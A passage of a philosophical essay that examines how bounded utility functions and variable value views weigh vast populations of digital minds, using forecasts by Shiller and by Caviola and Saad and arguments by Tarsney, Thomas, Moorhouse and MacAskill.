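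Shiller's other method starts from the hardware. Suppose the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second in 2050 and 0.1% of that capacity runs digital minds. If one mind needs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the chips can run 20,000 minds at once. If it needs only 10<sup>15</sup>, a common estimate for the human brain, they can run 20 million. In an optimistic scenario that assumes a mind needs no more computation than Llama-2 7B, a small language model, Shiller estimates 284 billion minds. The number of minds depends mostly on how much computation each one requires, which nobody knows.

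These figures also count minds that are switched off most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week and gives it a score of 0.87 for how fully it has the five traits. Weighted by running time and this score, a billion virtual friends count for as much as 31 million minds that run constantly and have all five traits in full. Even the weighted number doesn't measure welfare, because the score reflects how much a system resembles a mind, not how well its life goes.

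### What experts expect

The survey by Caviola and Saad asked about minds with subjective experience and at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a larger survey of AI researchers and the US public, found that the median respondent in each group also gave a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050.

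Caviola and Saad also asked how long it would take after the creation of the first digital mind for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans. Respondents had to assume that this first mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Welfare capacity equal to | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean time, leaving out "never" |
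|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The main reason for expecting such rapid growth is that training an AI system takes much more computation than running it. Anyone with enough hardware to train the first digital mind could probably run thousands or millions of copies soon afterwards. Weak demand, limited energy supplies, regulation or moral objections could slow this growth. The means are much higher than the medians because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries.

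A median of ten years to reach a trillion digital minds is hard to reconcile with Shiller's forecasts, whose highest estimates for 2050 are below 300 billion. One respondent calculated that a trillion minds, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, would need 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second in total. That is 50 times the capacity in Shiller's example, and digital minds would have to use all of that 10<sup>27</sup>. But the respondent counted improvements in algorithms as extra computation, and thought there might well be enough by the time the first digital mind arrives. Shiller's estimates by use also leave out the possibility that free digital minds make copies of themselves.

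The two forecasts also measure different things, because a single digital mind might have far more capacity for welfare than a human. Caviola and Saad, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom among others, explain that it could have more intense experiences, run faster and so have more experiences per hour, or expand onto more hardware. A billion minds with a thousand times our capacity would have the same total capacity as a trillion humans. Most respondents doubted that such minds would account for much of digital welfare in the first decade. The median estimate of the share from minds with over 1,000 times human capacity was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

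Capacity limits how well a life can go, but actual welfare can fall anywhere below that limit. Respondents leaned only slightly towards expecting the welfare of digital minds to be positive on balance, and a fifth expected it to be negative. If a trillion human-sized minds have lives that are on average a hundredth as good as a good human life, they add only ten billion to W.

### The long run

If Earth supports ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> more human lives. Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that settles space and runs digital minds on a mass scale could produce 10<sup>54</sup> years of human-like experience, enough for 10<sup>52</sup> lives of 100 years each.

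Bostrom's figure is about 10<sup>41</sup> times Shiller's highest estimates for 2050. Time alone cannot make up the difference, since a trillion minds would need 10<sup>42</sup> years to live that many lives. Because the figure depends on using the resources of a huge number of stars, it is an estimate of what might be physically possible, not a forecast.

By comparison, the digital minds of the next few decades would add little. Suppose 91 billion of them run constantly for a century, and a century of good experience counts as one good life. Even if all of them flourish, they add 9.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> good lives, slightly fewer than the number of humans ever born. If K is 10<sup>12</sup> and there is no other welfare in the universe, utility would be 0.08.

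### Which populations would saturate the bound?

The table gives the utility each of several populations would have if it were the only one. A population saturates the bound if its utility is above 0.99, which requires total welfare of more than 99 times K.

| Population | Total welfare | K = 10<sup>12</sup> | K = 10<sup>15</sup> | K = 10<sup>20</sup> | K = 10<sup>54</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
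| All humans so far, if their lives were good | 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.09 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| A trillion digital minds flourishing for a century | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.50 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan, if their lives were good | 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.96 | 0.02 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| The same mammals, if their welfare averaged zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
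| Ten billion humans at a time for a billion years | 10<sup>17</sup> | > 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Bostrom's spacefaring civilisation | 10<sup>52</sup> | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 153 such civilisations beyond our reach | 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | 0.60 |

If K is 10<sup>12</sup>, humans could saturate the bound without leaving Earth. If K is 10<sup>20</sup>, all the welfare that has existed on Earth so far falls far short of it, but a single spacefaring civilisation would exceed it by a factor of 10<sup>32</sup>. If K is 10<sup>54</sup>, even 153 such civilisations would not be enough.

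There is no agreed way to set K. The arguments for bounded utility imply at most that there is a ceiling, and they are equally compatible with a K of 1,000 and a K of 10<sup>100</sup>. The choice is more than a convention because K affects which gambles the agent accepts.

One could try to find K by asking people about gambles in an otherwise empty world. Someone who thinks 333 billion good lives for certain are as good as a 50% chance of a trillion has a K of a trillion. Someone with a K of 10<sup>20</sup> would need almost exactly 500 billion certain lives to match the same gamble. But few people have firm intuitions about the difference between 333 billion lives and 500 billion, and even fewer have them about numbers like 10<sup>52</sup>.

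Intuitions about smaller numbers are firmer, but they might not be consistent with any K. Many people would rather save one person for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. In a universe with B good lives, the running formula guarantees this preference only if K + B is less than about a billion. If the humans who have lived so far had good lives, and nothing offsets them, B alone is 100 times too large, and lowering K cannot help because K cannot be negative.

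If K were 10<sup>54</sup>, there would be plenty of room for Bostrom's civilisation. But in an otherwise empty world, the agent would let someone die for a one in 10<sup>53</sup> chance of creating enough good lives.

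## Does a large background make a bounded view count digital minds in full?

A large background makes each further good life add very little utility, but it shrinks gains for humans and digital minds alike, and most choices depend on how those gains compare. If the background is large enough, a bounded view may rank options almost exactly as an additive view does, so that a trillion digital minds with good lives count a trillion times as much as one.

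Moorhouse and MacAskill make this argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, which asks how hard it would be to reach a future nearly as good as possible. They compare a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy, free people at a time live in our solar system, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future on a far larger scale and otherwise extinction. An additive view favours the small chance of the near-best future. That looks fanatical, which is one reason to put a ceiling on value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would not avoid this result. The universe very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and a smoothly flattening curve is almost straight over a small change.

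Suppose the utopia lasts a billion years and people live for a century, so that it contains 10<sup>18</sup> good lives, and the near-best future contains 10<sup>52</sup>. Under the running formula, with K at 10<sup>12</sup> and nobody else in the universe, the utopia is better by a factor of 100,000. If 153 civilisations with 10<sup>52</sup> good lives each exist beyond our reach, the long shot is better by a factor of about 10<sup>29</sup>. This factor is within 1% of the ratio of expected welfare, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the comparison.

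The idea has precedents. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, credit a 2014 blog post by Carl Shulman with sketching an argument much like theirs. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, showed that an unaffected background population leads average utilitarianism and related theories to conclusions people had associated with total utilitarianism.

### How short must the stretch be?

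A curve can bend sharply within a short distance, so the argument needs a measure of bending. Pratt's measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, serves the purpose, because it is the proportional rate at which the slope falls as welfare rises. If that rate is never more than r over a stretch of length x, the slope at the end is at least exp(−rx) times the slope at the start. So a bounded view treats gains of up to x almost additively if

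x × (−u″/u′) is much less than 1

all the way from B to B + x, where B is the background welfare.

For the running formula with positive B, this quantity is 2x / (K + B) at the start of the stretch and falls from there. The gain therefore has to be small next to K + B. We can also say exactly how much the view discounts a larger gain. If we divide the utility of adding x good lives by the utility of adding just one, x digital minds count for as much as

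x × (K + B) / (K + B + x)

single lives. For the exponential function, the condition is that x / K must be small, whatever the background. The table shows what share of their full weight 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds receive, with K at 10<sup>12</sup>.

| Background welfare | Running formula | Exponential function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10% | 1% |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 50% | 1% |
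| 10<sup>15</sup> | 91% | 1% |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 99.9% | 1% |

Under the running formula, no number of digital minds can count for more than K + B lives. If the background consists only of Earth's past mammals, and their welfare comes to 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, a billion digital minds count almost in full, but a spacefaring civilisation of 10<sup>52</sup> minds counts as only 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Such a civilisation would count almost in full only if the background included other civilisations on a similar scale.

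Because B is total welfare, a background straightens the curve only if it moves that total far from zero, in either direction. A background of great suffering therefore straightens it, but a vast background of good and bad lives that cancel out does not.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument fails for the exponential function because that function approaches its ceiling too fast. For the running formula, −u″/u′ multiplied by W never exceeds 2 when W is positive, so the slope barely changes over any gain that is small relative to the background. For the exponential function, the same product is W / K, which grows without limit as W increases. In a universe with 10<sup>54</sup> good lives, a gain of 10<sup>14</sup> is proportionally tiny, yet the slope of the exponential curve falls by a factor of exp(100) over that gain. The argument therefore requires a smooth curve that approaches its ceiling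 slowly.

To keep the upper bound effective, someone could choose two exponentials spliced together at zero, which also have a lower bound. As long as every possible total is positive, 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds then never count for more than K lives. But this function gives the same strange results as the exponential function when a project succeeds only in worlds with a large background.

The argument also assumes that we are deciding only for ourselves. Some decision theorists think we should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons as we do. If the distant civilisations face the same choice and reason as we do, much of what looked like background would depend on the decision, and the gain would no longer be small compared with the rest.

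### Views that use the number of beings

Some philosophers flatten the contribution of population size instead of total welfare. Thomas Hurka introduced these variable value views in 1983. In their simplest form, the value of a world is

average welfare × g(number of beings)

where g never falls as the population grows, has a ceiling, and flattens as it approaches it. While g is nearly straight, this behaves like total utilitarianism, and once g levels off, it behaves like average utilitarianism. The ceiling on g does not by itself put a ceiling on value. If a single digital mind could have unlimited welfare, the average could rise without limit too, so the view is bounded only if there is a limit to how good one life can be.

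Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable value views converge on critical-level utilitarianism as the background grows. On that additive view, each being contributes its welfare minus a fixed critical level, so creating a being below that level makes the world worse even if its life is good. The critical level here is the average welfare of the background. Convergence means that the two views come to agree on which option is better and on the relative sizes of differences in value.

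The reasoning is easiest to see for average utilitarianism. Suppose the background has N beings with average welfare c, and an option adds n beings. The new average exceeds c by

(sum of w − c over the added beings) / (N + n)

where w is each added being's welfare. When N is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest sum. That sum is exactly what a critical-level utilitarian maximises.

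For a variable value view, we can let g(n) be n / (K + n), with K now a number of beings. The value of a world is then its total welfare divided by K plus its population, and adding a being makes the world better only if the being's welfare is above

c × N / (K + N)

This threshold is close to zero when the background is small, reaches half of c when N equals K, and approaches c as N grows further. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the threshold has the same limit for every g of the required shape. They cannot say in general how large the background must be for the threshold to get close to that limit, because g might stay almost linear up to any given population size.

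The result matters a great deal for digital minds whose welfare is close to the background's average. If the background is vast and its average welfare is 0.5, creating 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds with a welfare of 0.51 counts as a benefit of 10<sup>12</sup> units, while creating the same number at 0.49 counts as an equally large loss, even though every one of those minds has a good life. The running formula ranks both projects as improvements. On a variable value view, a difference in welfare too small for anyone to measure would decide whether the project was a large benefit or a large loss.

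The average welfare could be negative if the background consists mainly of small animals. If the average were −0.01, creating 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds at −0.005 would count as an improvement worth 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> units, even though each of their lives would be bad.

### How much background do these views need?

Average utilitarianism can agree with total utilitarianism about which option is better even when the background population is much smaller than the number of people one option would create. In a talk on *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney compares raising ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 with creating 10<sup>32</sup> new people at 1.5. With no background, average utilitarianism favours helping the existing people, because that gives an average of 2 instead of about 1.5. If there are also 10<sup>13</sup> beings with an average welfare of zero, it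 favours creating the new people, because that still gives an average of almost 1.5, while helping the ten billion gives only about 0.002. The theorem's threshold for this case is about 3.3 billion background beings.

It takes a far larger background population for average and total utilitarianism to agree on how much better one option is than to agree on which is better. With 10<sup>13</sup> background beings, creating the 10<sup>32</sup> people raises the average about 1,500 times as much as helping the ten billion does. Under total utilitarianism, the ratio is about 10<sup>22</sup>. Creating even more people would hardly change the average utilitarian figure, because the new people already make up nearly the whole population.

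Tarsney and Thomas find the same pattern when they ask what the present generation should sacrifice to make an existential catastrophe less likely. They suppose that ten billion people now have a welfare of 1, that 10<sup>17</sup> future people would have a welfare of 2, and that the background average is zero. Without a background, an average utilitarian who starts from an even chance of catastrophe would have each person give up at most about 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> units of welfare to lower that chance by one in 100 million. A background of 10<sup>13</sup> raises this limit to 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and one of 10<sup>20</sup> raises it to 0.2, a fifth of each person's welfare, which is also the limit on an additive view. The future people could as easily be digital minds, and an average utilitarian would count them in full only when the background greatly outnumbered them.

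Unlike the running formula, these views are affected by a background population whose total welfare is zero, because beings with neutral lives add to the population and so dilute the average. Someone who expects a universe full of insects with neutral lives should therefore expect a variable value view to behave additively, and Bounded Expected Totalism to behave as if the universe were empty.

### Many barely good lives

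Variable value views are attractive partly because they seem to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The conclusion matters for digital minds because it may be cheaper to run huge numbers of barely happy minds than a smaller number of flourishing ones.

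Spears and Budolfson argue that theories only seem to avoid the conclusion because its usual definition leaves out unaffected people. In their example, ten people already exist with a welfare of −10 each. We can add either ten people at 9 each or 10,000 people at one millionth each. Adding the excellent lives raises the average to −0.5, and adding the barely good ones raises it to about −0.01, so average utilitarianism recommends the barely good lives, while total utilitarianism recommends the excellent ones.

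Spears and Budolfson also prove a general result whose main assumption, Aggregation, is roughly that a fixed group's welfare matters less and less to the overall assessment as the number of other people grows. Any theory that satisfies this and a few further assumptions implies what they call the very repugnant conclusion. Against some background, it is better to add many terrible lives together with enough barely good ones than to add any given number of excellent lives. Average and variable value utilitarianism both satisfy the assumptions. Spears and Budolfson infer that population ethics should stop trying to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because every plausible theory implies nearly identical conclusions.

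That inference does not make variable value views more attractive. Tarsney and Thomas point out that they also lead to Strong Sadistic Addition, the claim that it can be better to add people with terrible lives than people with good ones. Suppose again that the background average is 0.5. Adding a million digital minds in torment, at a welfare level of −10, counts as a loss of about 10.5 million units, while adding two billion minds with good lives at 0.49 counts as a loss of 20 million. On a variable value view with a large enough background, it is therefore better to create the tormented minds. Variable value views imply versions of both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, whereas an additive view implies only one of them. Bounded Expected Totalism always ranks a higher total above a lower one, so it avoids the sadistic conclusion but implies Parfit's original repugnant conclusion.

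Some non-additive views do not become additive with a large background. In geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, the weight on each being's welfare falls by a constant factor with each step up from the worst off. With a large background, this view gives almost absolute priority to the worse off. If enough beings already have a welfare of 100, adding two at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and another at 1,000. A digital mind with a superb life would count for almost nothing. As with the exponential utility function, the weights fall so fast that a large background does not make them nearly equal.

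### A small chance of a small universe

The discussion so far has assumed that the background is known. Tarsney and Thomas say that their results extend to gambles if the background is *certain* to be large enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill say only that vast numbers of alien civilisations are "very likely", which is a much weaker claim on a bounded view.

We can use the running formula to calculate how much weaker. Let K be 10<sup>12</sup>, and suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that the background is 10<sup>15</sup> good lives and a 1% chance that it is only 10<sup>10</sup>.

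| Background | Credence | Marginal value | Credence × marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 1% | 9.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 99% | 1.0 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 9.9 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |

The unlikely small background has about 10,000 times as much influence as the likely large one. The two would have equal influence only if the person's credence in the small background fell to about one in a million.

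This does not affect a choice between helping a hundred digital minds and helping a hundred humans, provided success is equally likely whatever the background is. Both gains are small next to K, so the view treats them additively in either universe. It does change how the view treats large numbers. If the background were certainly 10<sup>15</sup>, digital minds could count for up to 10<sup>15</sup> lives. With a 1% credence in the small background, they can count for no more than 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, nearly the same limit as in an empty universe.

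The closest published argument concerns average utilitarianism. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney (2021) imagines Ava, who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only being with a mind. If it is false, she thinks there are 10<sup>18</sup> beings with welfare. She can give a thousand others a thousand units of welfare each, or take one unit for herself. Helping the others almost certainly raises average welfare, but only by 10<sup>−12</sup>. Taking the unit raises it by 1 if solipsism is true, an expected gain of 10<sup>−9</sup>. That is a thousand times larger, so under average utilitarianism Ava should be selfish. Tarsney credits a 2017 blog post by Caspar Oesterheld with first noticing the problem.

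Solipsism is only the extreme case. Tarsney also considers an average utilitarian who is 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain 10<sup>50</sup> beings with welfare, and 1% confident that it will contain only 10<sup>20</sup>. Her view implies that the possibility of the smaller population should influence her choices 10<sup>28</sup> times as much as that of the larger one. Variable value views have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they make small worlds matter less.

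Bounded Expected Totalism is safer than average utilitarianism in one respect, because its marginal value can never exceed 1/K. A universe with one inhabitant therefore matters no more than a universe with a billion. With K at 10<sup>12</sup> and a known alternative of 10<sup>15</sup> good lives, a one-in-a-billion credence in solipsism has a thousandth of the influence of the ordinary picture of the world. The bounded view is more exposed in another respect, because far above K its marginal value falls with the square of the background population, while under average utilitarianism it falls only in proportion. If the alternative to solipsism is instead 10<sup>18</sup> good lives, solipsism has a thousand times more influence than the ordinary picture. And if everyone in Tarsney's second example has a good life, the factor of 10<sup>28</sup> becomes 10<sup>58</sup>.

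### When the background depends on whether computers can feel

Tarsney notes that these views discount, among other hypotheses, those on which relatively simple AI systems are sentient, because they imply a larger population. Under the running formula, the discount can fall entirely on digital minds, because machine experience here is linked to digital minds elsewhere.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that computers can have experiences. If they can, other civilisations have filled their galaxies with digital minds and the background is 10<sup>15</sup> good lives, rather than 10<sup>10</sup> if they cannot. Saving a human does good either way, but helping an AI system does good only if computers can have experiences, and in that case the larger background means that each extra good life adds less value on a bounded view. Saving the human would be worth twice as much as helping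 the AI system on an additive view, because of the even chance, but about a million times as much under the running formula.

The numbers are invented, but a local-linearity argument that starts from a known background leaves out the effect entirely, because in that argument the size of the background and whether computers are sentient are separate questions.

### Could reasoning about our own existence help?

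*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Ava has ignored the evidence of her own existence. It relies on the self-indication assumption, which is that we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all possible people. If God tossed a fair coin and made one inhabited planet on heads and 99 equally populated ones on tails, we should be 99% confident of tails. The assumption multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people it implies. Average utilitarianism divides the value of helping someone by this number, so the two effects cancel.

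Under the running formula, the gain in probability and the loss in marginal value generally do not cancel. Suppose that each unit of background welfare corresponds to one person. In the example with 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>, the assumption makes the larger background 100,000 times likelier relative to the smaller one, and the larger one then has ten times as much influence. If the larger background is 10<sup>18</sup> instead, its marginal value falls by another factor of a million, but its relative probability rises only another thousandfold. The smaller background then has more influence again, by a factor of about 100.

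The assumption also has serious problems. Commenters on the post object that it makes an infinite population virtually certain, in which case the running formula gives no answer. They add that any credence in a rival way of reasoning about our existence brings the problem back. The author concedes another difficulty, raised by Nick Bostrom. Suppose two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Under the assumption, we should be almost certain of that theory without doing the experiment that could decide between them.

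### The shape of the uncertainty

The view can stay close to additive rankings even when the background might be small. Suppose that the background welfare is equally likely to be any number between −10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>. The utility curve is steep only near zero. A gain of x carries the total across that steep part from almost any starting point between −x and 0, so the chance of crossing it is proportional to x. As long as x is much larger than K and much smaller than 10<sup>17</sup>, a gain a thousand times as large is worth about a thousand times as much. The same proportion holds for smaller gains, because the curve is nearly straight over such short distances.

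With this uncertainty, the 5% chance of 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds is about 50 times as good as the sure plan for 10<sup>11</sup> humans, as on an additive view. The same effect explains Tarsney's result that a wide enough independent background can make a gamble stochastically dominant.

The answer changes if the person is unsure of the background's order of magnitude. Suppose they know the background is positive and spread their credence evenly over the powers of ten from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>54</sup>. Backgrounds below K then have a probability of 4.5% but supply about 95% of the expected marginal value. As a result, no number of digital minds can count for more than about 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> lives.

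Neither pattern is obviously right. Our uncertainty about the number of civilisations seems to span orders of magnitude, which favours the second. Our uncertainty about whether animal lives are good or bad means the total could be positive or negative. That makes something like the first more plausible, though we surely don't think every total up to some limit is equally likely. How far a bounded view discounts digital minds depends on how these two kinds of uncertainty combine.

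### What protection is left?

The most that digital minds can count for also determines how well the bound protects against Pascalian offers. If no number of minds can count for more than M lives, saving one life for sure is better than any long shot with a probability below 1/M. The table applies this to the choice between bednets and hardware research with a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of success, assuming that K is 10<sup>12</sup> and that the background is independent of whether the research succeeds.

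| Belief about the background | Most lives that digital minds can count for | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 10<sup>12</sup> | Bednets, by 1,000 to 1 |
| Certainly 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | About equal |
| Certainly 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> | Research, by 100,000 to 1 |
| 1% on 10<sup>10</sup>, 99% on 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Bednets, by 900 to 1 |
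| 1% on 10<sup>10</sup>, 99% on 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Bednets, by 990 to 1 |
| Even over powers of ten from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>54</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Bednets, by almost 800 to 1 |
| Even over totals from −10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | Research, by 100 to 1 |

For someone certain of a vast background, the bound gives no useful protection against long shots. It would still rule out those with probabilities below about one in 10<sup>54</sup>, but the research is far more likely to succeed than that, and it is worth as much on the bounded view as on an additive one. A modest credence in a small background restores nearly all of the original protection.

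The drawback of this protection is that a minute probability of a nearly empty universe can determine the choice. In the fifth row of the table, that probability could fall from 1% to about one in 10<sup>79</sup> before the research became the better option. A much higher K would remove this sensitivity, but it would also remove the protection.

A mugger could exploit this by promising to help just one person in a universe where almost nobody else exists, rather than an absurd number of people. Suppose the victim gives such a universe one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> and is otherwise certain that 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> good lives exist elsewhere. The victim could instead spend the money on giving a billion people good lives, if the universe is as full as it seems. Under the running formula, the mugger's offer has more than 10<sup>55</sup> times the expected utility of that alternative.

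## Does helping one digital mind matter less when there are very many?

Suppose 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds each have a good life, everyone else's welfare comes to 10<sup>10</sup> good lives, and K is 10<sup>12</sup>. If the digital minds are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad, total utility is already near its upper bound, so helping any one of them adds very little. Whether this makes their claims weaker than ours depends on how sure we are that they are sentient.

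### If we know that they are sentient

Without the digital minds, one more good life would add 9.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> to utility. With them, it adds 9.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, about 10,000 times less. But everyone's welfare counts equally in the formula, so helping a human loses value by the same factor. A donor who can give the same benefit to one human or to one digital mind has equal reason to do either. Giving that benefit to two digital minds is twice as good as giving it to one human, as it would be in a nearly empty universe.

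A writer on the forum LessWrong makes the same point in the discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, using the example of an altruistic immortal who lived among the ancient Egyptians. The immortal wonders whether the good done then leaves less reason to do good now. The writer argues that it need not, because the immortal is now "trading less valuable welfare off against other less valuable welfare". The only exceptions the writer sees are cases like Pascal's mugging, which offer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

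Another exception is anything we care about that is not part of total welfare, such as keeping the $2,000, to which the donor gave a fixed utility. Suppose someone assigns a fixed utility of 10<sup>−14</sup> to keeping a promise. Without the digital minds, they should break it if doing so would provide a benefit worth just over a hundredth of a good life. With the digital minds, they should keep it unless breaking it would save at least 103 lives, whether human or digital.

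Rights can become almost absolute in the same way. Some moral theories let us infringe a person's rights only when enough is at stake. If the threshold is a utility of 10<sup>−6</sup>, saving about a million lives would reach it in a world without digital minds. Once 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds exist, reaching it requires saving more than ten billion lives, which is more than all the non-digital welfare in the example. Goods valued on a separate scale, such as natural beauty, also come to matter more relative to lives. If preserving a species has a fixed utility of 10<sup>−15</sup>, it matters a thousandth as much as saving a life before the digital minds exist, and as much as saving ten lives afterwards.

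As Beckstead warned, self-interest gains in the same way if someone gives their own life a fixed utility. It does not gain if they instead count their own welfare a hundred times over as part of W. A digital mind could use the same reasoning to ignore humans.

These results assume that the bound is a limit on value. If the bound is instead an attitude to risk, we can weigh the promise against the lives themselves, at least when we know how many we would save.

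The number of minds also affects how much it matters to treat them all better. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) measures the risk of AI suffering by multiplying the probability that a type of system is conscious, the number of such systems and how much they might suffer. On an additive measure like this, a hundred times as many minds means a hundred times as much at stake. Under the running formula, if a trillion digital minds exist, making all their lives 1% better adds 0.0025 to utility. If 100 trillion exist, the same reform adds only 0.0001, because marginal value has fallen faster than the number of beneficiaries has grown. The reform is worth most when digital welfare equals K plus everyone else's welfare, and each additional mind beyond that level makes it less important.

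### Helping one mind and creating trillions

The ceiling has a different effect when we are deciding whether the digital minds will exist at all. Utility starts at about 0.01. The first trillion minds raise it by 0.49, and the next 99 trillion together raise it by another 0.49. All further minds together would add less than 0.01. The choice is still enormously important because it could take the world from near the bottom of the positive range to near the top, but beyond the first few trillion, the number of minds hardly affects its importance.

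When the outcome is certain, creating more minds is always better than creating fewer, so the cap matters only when we have to accept some risk to get a larger number. For example, creating 10<sup>14</sup> minds for certain is slightly better than a 99% chance of creating any finite number, however large.

Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that makes this hard to accept. They start with a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we could change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives if the raffle succeeds, except that 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. That seems clearly better. A further change saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such steps, the mechanism saves 10<sup>1003</sup> lives or, if it fails, none. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final version is better than the original.

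We can apply the same steps to digital minds, starting from a plan to create 10<sup>14</sup> of them. Under the running formula, the first 16 steps are improvements but the next one is not. It would create 10<sup>31</sup> minds instead of 10<sup>30</sup> in 99% of cases, but one fewer, out of nearly 10<sup>14</sup>, in the other 1%. A defender of the bound therefore has to say that a 1% chance of losing one mind can outweigh a 99% chance of gaining 9 × 10<sup>30</sup> others, even though a single digital mind can count for very little against a promise when total value is near the ceiling.

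### If their sentience is uncertain

Nobody knows whether digital minds would be sentient. On an additive view, we need only multiply the value of a benefit by the probability that its recipient is sentient. If there is a 10% chance that a digital mind is sentient, giving it a benefit is worth a tenth as much as giving a human the same benefit, however many other digital minds there are.

If either all digital minds are sentient or none are, then on a bounded view the number of other digital minds also affects how much good it does to help one. Helping one does good only in the worlds where they are all sentient, and those are the worlds closest to the ceiling, as in the case where other civilisations had filled their galaxies with digital minds.

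The following calculation is our own, though it has close precedents. Let P be the probability that digital minds are sentient. Let h be the marginal value of welfare if they are, and l its marginal value if they are not. One unit of welfare then has an expected utility of

- P·h if we offer it to a digital mind, which can receive it only if it is sentient
- P·h + (1 − P)·l if we give it to a human.

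The value of helping the digital mind, as a fraction of the value of helping the human, is therefore

P·h / (P·h + (1 − P)·l)

With P at 0.1, h is 9.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> and l is 9.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, as before. P·h is 9.8 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, while (1 − P)·l is 8.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. So helping the digital mind is worth about 1/90,000 as much as helping the human, rather than a tenth as much, as on an additive view. If a donor could help either one human or 50,000 digital minds, helping the digital minds would be worth 5,000 times as much as helping the human on an additive view, but less than helping the human on the bounded view.

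To see what drives this, let B be everyone else's welfare and D the digital minds' welfare if they are sentient. The number of digital minds we would have to help to do as much expected good as helping one human is

1 + (1 − P)/P × (1 + D / (K + B))²

The discount is therefore severe only if digital welfare is large compared with K + B. The table gives this number for a 10% chance of sentience.

| Digital welfare, if sentient | Other welfare 10<sup>10</sup> | Other welfare 10<sup>14</sup> | Other welfare 10<sup>17</sup> |
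|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 37 | 10 | 10 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 90,000 | 37 | 10 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 880 million | 90,000 | 12 |

With other welfare at 10<sup>17</sup>, the ratio for 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds returns to about 1 in 10, because the utility curve is nearly straight over the range they could affect. But this holds only if the other welfare is certain to be that large. If there is a 1% chance that it is only 10<sup>10</sup>, the ratio falls back to about 1 in 90,000.

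If K is 10<sup>12</sup>, the populations forecasters expect soon are too small to cause much discount. Shiller's high estimate for 2050 was 91 billion digital minds. If that many flourished for a century, helping 12 of them would do as much expected good as helping one human.

### Precedents for the calculation

The closest precedent is how average utilitarianism discounts large populations, which Tarsney calls "small-population swamping" in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*. With 10<sup>10</sup> other beings, 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds and a 10% chance of sentience, the average view also gives a ratio of about 1 in 90,000, but the match is a coincidence. Counting the digital minds makes the population 10,000 times larger, so marginal value under average utilitarianism falls by a factor of 10,000. Under the running formula, marginal value falls with the square of K +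 W, which becomes only 100 times larger, so it falls by the same factor.

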